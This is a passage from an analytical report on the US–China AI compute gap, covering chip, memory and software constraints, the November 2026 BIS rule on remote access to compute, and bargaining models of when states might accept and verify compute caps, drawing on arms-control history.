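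Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside it to feed it data quickly. Chinese companies stockpiled this memory before Washington closed off supplies, according to Rhodium, but the stockpile will run down as they use it. Huawei plans to put 288 gigabytes on its Ascend 970 in 2028, as much as three or four H100s have, so each new chip will need more memory. IDC's *人工智能行业：2026年中国人工智能计算力发展评估报告* (2026) forecasts that memory factories will expand more slowly than demand for AI, even outside China. If SMIC doubled its output of processors and Chinese memory makers could not keep up, China would be left with unfinished chips. Memory could easily be the tightest limit until 2028 or so.

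Software is the constraint on Chinese chips that is most likely to ease. Developers have spent years writing for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and in 2025 Rhodium judged it far easier to use than CANN, Huawei's equivalent. Huawei's chip designers now say that leading laboratories depend on CUDA much less than they did two years ago. The designers have an interest in saying so, but DeepSeek has worked with Huawei's Ascend chips for more than a year and recently released tools to help other developers do the same. Export controls can do little to stop this, because Chinese engineers can write the software themselves.

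### The November rule and rented compute

Since January 2026, Washington has considered export licences for Nvidia's H200 case by case. Nvidia has begun small deliveries, which brought in less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue in the quarter ending in July. Beijing has also held back sales by requiring companies to seek approval for imports. Xu acknowledges that Huawei's chips are slower but argues for buying Chinese because nobody abroad can cut off the supply.

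There is no reliable total for the compute that Chinese companies rent in third countries. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) pointed out that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not give one when it restricted the practice in November.

The rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) took the 750 figure from TechCrunch.

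At the utilisation assumed earlier, 750 H100s could repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about four months, but a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take them more than ten years. The threshold applies to one data centre or several linked ones, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A Chinese company might therefore still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected providers to run experiments and serve customers.

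Providers already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the rule also covers models that someone else trains on the rented chips and then supplies to a Chinese company. Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, unless the buyer is an American company that meets reporting conditions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says foreign chip factories will find it harder to fill orders from designers the US government has not approved. Huawei got its Taiwanese processors through that kind of order.

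The rule may not last in this form. BIS had previously advised that its export regulations did not cover selling computing power as a service, and it had urged Congress to extend its authority by law. This history, set out in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), would help any company that challenged the rule in court. The government was also divided. In an unusual step, BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

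China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November if Washington persisted with its new AI chip restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The trade truce expires in January 2027, which gives Beijing an early chance to act. In 2025 Beijing restricted rare earth exports after BIS declared that using Ascend chips broke American rules, and Washington later allowed sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip. Rhodium argues that if Washington lets Nvidia sell better chips whenever Huawei improves, backing Huawei gets Beijing better chips from both companies.

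### Narrow, hold or widen

The absolute gap in compute will almost certainly grow for the next few years, but the ratio depends on how much each side adds. If the leader has 100 units and the trailing power 10, as before, and the leader adds another 100 in a year, the trailing power must add 10 to keep the ratio at 10 to 1. If its factories supply only 3, roughly in line with the production estimates, it has to get the other 7 from Nvidia or from smugglers. Otherwise the ratio rises to about 15 to 1.

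The ratio is more likely to widen than to narrow until about 2028, unless Washington loosens its controls or American companies slow down. The main reason for doubt is the fast growth in China's official figures, which may mean that the ratio is holding steady. After 2028 the ratio depends mostly on memory and on whether a Chinese EUV machine works in a factory, and a forecast for 2030 is little better than a guess. CSIS thinks the United States might not learn of a major Chinese advance until one or two years after it happened.

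## How a shifting balance changes what each side will accept

Washington and Beijing each have to guess how large the compute gap will become. A government signs a cap if it expects to do better under it than in a race without one, so its forecast of the gap matters as much as the gap today.

### Setting a cap against the race

Suppose again that the leading power has 100 units of compute and the trailing power has 10, or about 91 and 9 per cent of the total. Each side cares about its eventual share and values the extra safety of any cap at 15 percentage points of share, an invented figure. A freeze keeps the shares at 91 and 9 per cent, and an equal ceiling brings both to 50 per cent. The table shows how many points each side gains or loses by signing.

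| Split expected without a cap (leader–trailing) | Freeze: leader | Freeze: trailing | Equal ceiling: leader | Equal ceiling: trailing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95–5 | +11 | +19 | −30 | +60 |
| 91–9 | +15 | +15 | −26 | +56 |
| 70–30 | +36 | −6 | −5 | +35 |
| 60–40 | +46 | −16 | +5 | +25 |
| 40–60 | +66 | −36 | +25 | +5 |

A freeze suits both sides while they expect the gap to hold steady or widen. As the trailing power's prospects improve, the leader likes a freeze more, because it protects a lead that would otherwise shrink. The trailing power likes it less, and in this example rejects the freeze once it expects more than 24 per cent of the total.

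Under an equal ceiling, by contrast, the leader refuses to sign while it expects to keep more than 65 per cent, and signs when the race looks close. The trailing power gains less from the ceiling as its prospects improve, but it still signs unless it expects to end up far ahead.

In the 70–30 row, neither cap works. The two sides could instead fix their shares at 70 and 30, much as the naval powers fixed theirs at 5 to 3, and each would gain the full 15 points. But that requires the two sides to have similar forecasts. If the leader expects to hold 90 per cent of the total and the trailing power expects to hold 45, the leader will not accept less than 75 and the trailing power will not accept less than 30. These minimums add up to 105, so no ratio satisfies both.

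Governments find it hard to correct such disagreements by talking. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) uses the 1904 war between Japan and Russia as an example. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan knew more about its reformed army than Russia did, but Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining the war plan would have spoiled it. Beijing has a similar difficulty with its chip factories. Publishing their yields could persuade Washington that China was catching up, but it would also reveal the factories' weak points.

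### Promises about later strength

Two governments with identical forecasts can still fail to agree because of what political scientists call a commitment problem. Both would gain from a bargain if both kept it, but at least one will later have a reason to break it, and no court can enforce it.

Fearon's model concerns war, but its logic also applies to compute caps. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 a year, and each values every year at 90 per cent of the one before, so the whole future is worth 10. The declining state has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war today and a 50 per cent chance from next year on. Fighting would reduce its payoff by 2. If it fights now, its expected payoff is 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6.

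If the declining state waits, the rising state can at most concede the whole prize this year, which is worth 1. From next year the rising state can demand 70 per cent of the prize, because the declining state would rather give up that much than fight at even odds. The remaining 30 per cent is worth 2.7 today, so waiting is worth at most 3.7 in total. The declining state attacks because it expects more than that from fighting now.

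A permanent split of 70 to 30 in the declining state's favour would give it 7 and the rising state 3, which is better for both than war. But after a year the rising state could demand more, and both know it. Neither state has misread the other's intentions. The declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, not an attack.

Fearon thinks this helps explain why war broke out in 1914. German leaders feared Russia's growing army. Russia might have wanted to promise not to press Austria too hard in the Balkans, but such a promise would have been so difficult to enforce that it was not worth making.

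Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds that the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, can make bargaining fail in several kinds of conflict. Sometimes the thing the states are bargaining over causes the shift. Powell's examples include Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938, where each concession would make Germany stronger in the next round.

An equal compute ceiling set above the trailing power's current level lets that power catch up, after which it can ask for a higher ceiling or leave the agreement. China might sincerely promise in 2027 to accept the same ceiling in 2031, but a later Chinese government would decide whether to keep that promise.

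If both states have nuclear weapons, a worried leader would be more likely to refuse the treaty or tighten its chip controls than to attack. However, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state nears superintelligence.

Fearon's partial remedy is for the rising state to limit the sources of its new strength, or hand some of them over. The rising state can gain from this because its rival then has less reason to act early. For compute, that would mean limiting chip factories as well as chips. China would be restricting the domestic supply it most wants, so it would probably ask for a lot in return.

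The leader has a commitment problem too. A freeze leaves it with ten times the compute, and the trailing side has only the leader's word that it will not exploit the advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how a country with powerful AI could reassure others that it would respect their sovereignty. One idea is to write that commitment into the rules that govern how the AI behaves. But current training methods do not always make models follow such rules, and a foreign government would still have to check that the model in use was the one it had been shown. A joint agreement might allow firmer commitments than one country could make alone.

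### What inspectors would see

Inspection could in principle reassure both sides about cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that governments often refuse it because inspectors who can see enough to catch a violation may also see things that would help their own country in a war.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement has to meet two conditions. The chance of catching a cheat must be high enough to deter cheating, and the inspectors must not learn so much that their government would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. To use invented figures, if deterrence needs a 60 per cent chance of detection but any inspection that gives more than 40 per cent would expose military secrets, no level of inspection meets both conditions. If inspections revealed only whether a side was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was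 to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman test this on three sets of arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. To confirm the suspension, inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and interview staff of the office that both hid weapons and guarded his life, while the United States was trying to have him overthrown.

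Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships because spies and newspapers could count them without inspectors. They never agreed to limit armies or aircraft. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would reveal how low its stocks of war material were, a shortage that the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

Compute looks like a hard case on this theory because military and civilian users run the same chips and small sites can matter. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add that states do not want to limit valuable civilian uses of a technology along with the military ones.

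Inspection would also burden the two sides unequally. Coe and Vaynman expect it to harm security less in a country with a free press, where civilian firms own the relevant sites, than in one where the government conceals much of what it does. American data centres are closer to the first case, though they contain trade secrets, and Chinese ones are probably closer to the second. A trailing power may also want to hide how far behind it is. China might therefore become more willing to admit inspectors as its chips improve, although by then it would have more sites to inspect.

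The United States and the Soviet Union solved a similar problem in the 1987 treaty that banned their intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided they could not accept such inspections themselves. They settled for inspecting one missile factory, where a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

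Scher and Thiergart describe possible equivalents for AI. A tamper-resistant processor attached to each chip could compare the contents of its memory with the work its owner declared, without showing inspectors the code. They judged in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Most of the other methods they describe need years of research before use.

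### When to negotiate

People who think a compute agreement is possible disagree about which balance of power would produce it.

Some would wait for parity, when a freeze and an equal ceiling amount to the same thing. Neither side would have a lead to protect, and American senators could vote for equal limits without feeling that they were giving anything away. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay, argues that symmetry defeated American tariffs because both sides could retaliate, but helps with AI safety because each government is exposed to the other's accidents.

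A country seldom reaches parity and stops. If China caught up by growing faster, it would expect to pull ahead, and in the table above a trailing power that expects much more than half the total refuses even an equal ceiling. Parity in compute might also come only after the systems people wanted to prevent had been built.

Others want the leader to act while it is ahead. Washington can still offer things Beijing needs, such as advanced chips and access to cloud computing, but these will lose value as Chinese supply improves. It could also insist now on inspection rules that would be harder to obtain later. The China Focus essay notes that perhaps two dozen organisations across both countries hold the most advanced chips and models, so a rule made soon would have to cover only a few organisations.

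But a trailing power that expects to catch up can see this too, and it gains by waiting. An early offer would have to be better for China than the position it expects to hold in five or ten years, so Washington would have to give something up.

McGuire argues that only a widening gap will get Beijing to agree to terms. He sees three ways to change China's calculation. Washington could loosen its chip controls and hope for good behaviour, wait for a disaster to frighten both governments, or apply "maximum pressure" until China is much further behind. He thinks tighter controls could extend the American lead from eight months to between 18 and 24. He says AI capability doubles every four months, which would make an eight-month lead fourfold and an 18- to 24-month lead roughly 23- to 64-fold.

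McGuire argues that if China's gap with the United States were growing fast, China would start to see American AI as a threat to its own security and would find even modest limits on it worth negotiating for. Beijing would have little leverage, but it would be more likely to comply with an agreement because it would expect superior American systems to catch it cheating. Until then, McGuire would have the United States hold a narrow dialogue on safety and keep export controls off the agenda. He recalls that at the 2024 talks the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats who complained about the controls.

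The argument fits the first row of the table, where both sides gain from a freeze, and it fits Japan's acceptance of 60 per cent in 1922.

Two objections seem serious. First, a country with a two-year lead has little reason to limit itself, and McGuire does not explain why Washington would agree to constraints when it needed them least. Second, maximum pressure makes China the declining state in Fearon's model, and a government that expects much worse terms later may act before the gap opens. Bauschard warned that Beijing might do this over Taiwan. Opponents of the controls add that Washington already has plenty of leverage but little trust, which each new restriction reduces further.

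A trailing power might also demand a cap itself. If it sees a 60 per cent chance that the leader will make a decisive breakthrough and leave it with nothing, and a 40 per cent chance of drawing level, its expected share without a cap is 20 per cent. In the earlier example, a freeze at 9 per cent plus the safety gain is worth 24, so it should sign even a cap that preserves its disadvantage.

Something like this happened at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986. Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if the United States confined research on space-based missile defence, where it was ahead, to the laboratory for ten years. Ronald Reagan refused. The trailing power made a generous offer out of fear, but the leader did not want to restrict the research that had caused that fear.

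Beijing has made no comparable offer on AI. Its officials seem to worry more about being cut off from chips than about an American breakthrough, but their view could change quickly if AI systems began to visibly speed up American research.

### The Baruch Plan and SALT

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan for nuclear energy to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, starting with uranium mines, and would inspect the rest. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and give up its stock of about nine.

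The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied within days by proposing the reverse order, in which countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss controls. He also refused to give up the veto. At the end of December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. Soviet scientists had started their first reactor on 25 December, and they tested a bomb in August 1949.

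The Baruch Plan would have stopped the Soviet programme before it produced a weapon, while the Americans kept their knowledge of how to build one. Stalin's refusal is therefore consistent with a trailing power resisting a freeze that preserves its disadvantage. It also fits Coe and Vaynman's argument, since foreign inspectors would have travelled through a closed country that was weak after the war. The two governments probably also had different forecasts of when the Soviets could build a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought they might need as long as twenty years.

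The case is a problem for the view that a big enough lead brings a rival to terms, because the United States made its offer while it had a monopoly. McGuire could answer that Stalin expected the gap to close, so the lead gave Washington little leverage. By that reasoning, a lead works only if the trailing power believes it will last, and no American government can guarantee that.

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) are the main example of a trailing power accepting limits after reaching parity. In January 1964, when the United States had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, President Lyndon Johnson proposed a verified freeze on strategic missiles and bombers. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal. By 1969 it had about as many land-based intercontinental missiles as the United States. Talks began that November, and in 1972 the two sides froze their numbers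 of missile launchers.

Coe and Vaynman attribute the same sequence to better satellites. They argue that the 1964 proposal failed because the two sides could not check a freeze without intrusive inspections, and that SALT succeeded once satellites could count missile silos. Parity and better satellites arrived in the same years, so their effects cannot be separated in this case.

Other factors may also explain when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to arms control. McGuire stresses the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and says their nuclear talks had achieved nothing of substance before it. That overlooks the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, in which both countries agreed to ban nuclear explosions there, but the hotline and the test ban did follow the crisis within a year. The Soviets also changed their position on missile defences. Premier Alexei Kosygin rejected limits on them in 1967,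 but the Soviets accepted limits in 1972, after the Americans had decided to deploy a system of their own. The Soviet Union was the trailing power, and its fear of American technology may have contributed to that change.

Domestic politics may also matter. Jane Vaynman now argues that uncertainty caused by leadership changes or social unrest can open the way to arms control, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026). SALT began in the year Nixon took office.

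One refusal and one agreement are too few to show which of the many possible causes mattered. Two other trailing powers behaved differently from each other. Japan agreed to limits while it was well behind, then left the agreement twelve years later, while China doubled its warheads without accepting any limit on them. The arms race also continued after parity, with the world's stock of warheads rising until 1986. These cases can disprove a simple rule, such as that trailing powers never sign, but they can't be used to estimate the odds of an agreement on compute.

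### Gan's clock

The balance also affects whether a signed deal can last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which both countries stop improving their AI but their stocks of chips keep growing. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, took much of the scenario from the forecasters behind Plan A.

The follower starts six months behind and advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. Learning from the leader closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month and supplies 81 per cent of the follower's early progress. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn from it, so a follower that secretly kept going would need 12 months to catch up, and the leader would have that long to notice and respond.

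The time shrinks because compute doubles every six months during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating in the second year has the same capability as before but far more chips.

| Month of the pause | Time for the follower to catch up | Findings per month needed to deter cheating | Will both sides pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | Yes |
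| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | No |

The third column comes from a simple gamble. In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1. A cheat who gets caught ends up in the race. If p is the chance of being caught in time, cheating does not pay when

2.5 ≥ 1 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p),

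which means p must be at least 32 per cent. With less time available, inspectors have to work harder to reach the same chance. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so it will not spend more than that on monitoring. At Gan's assumed price, the two limits meet when the follower needs 6.9 months to catch up, which happens in month 18.9.

Compute parity makes the agreement harder to enforce. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the assumed price of monitoring, the agreement could not start, though it could at half that price.

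Cooperation lasts longer if an open race would eventually give each side equal control over the technology, as Gan assumes. If the leader would instead get 55 per cent, the follower gains less from cooperating and is more tempted to cheat, so cooperation lasts only until month 10.8. At 60 per cent, it lasts until month 2.9. A narrowing gap could therefore make an agreement more attractive to the trailing side, but it could also leave less time to catch violations.

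Gan says repeatedly that the dates are illustrative. The values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence, and the 12-month catch-up time is the Plan A team's judgment. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. A two-month delay in responding means cooperation ends at month 10.9. Even where deterrence works in the model, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time.

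Gan also treats being overtaken as the leader's loss. In the model's scenario, a follower that cheated for the whole 36-month pause would pass the frozen leader but would still not reach the most advanced systems first once the leader restarted, so the calculation holds only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. Gan counts the money and staff needed for monitoring but leaves out the secrets inspectors might learn, which Coe and Vaynman regard as the main obstacle. Including them would probably shorten the agreement.

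The leader's time to respond to cheating shrinks only because compute keeps growing. If the treaty also froze both countries' chips, a secret programme in the second year would have no more compute than one on the first day, and the follower would still need about a year to catch up. Washington would find that much safer, but Beijing has most reason to refuse such a freeze. An equal ceiling is acceptable to Beijing because it can keep building, but that growth gives Washington less time to respond if Beijing cheats. If both sides' compute doubled every three months instead of six, Gan's limit would fall from month 18.9 to month 10.9.
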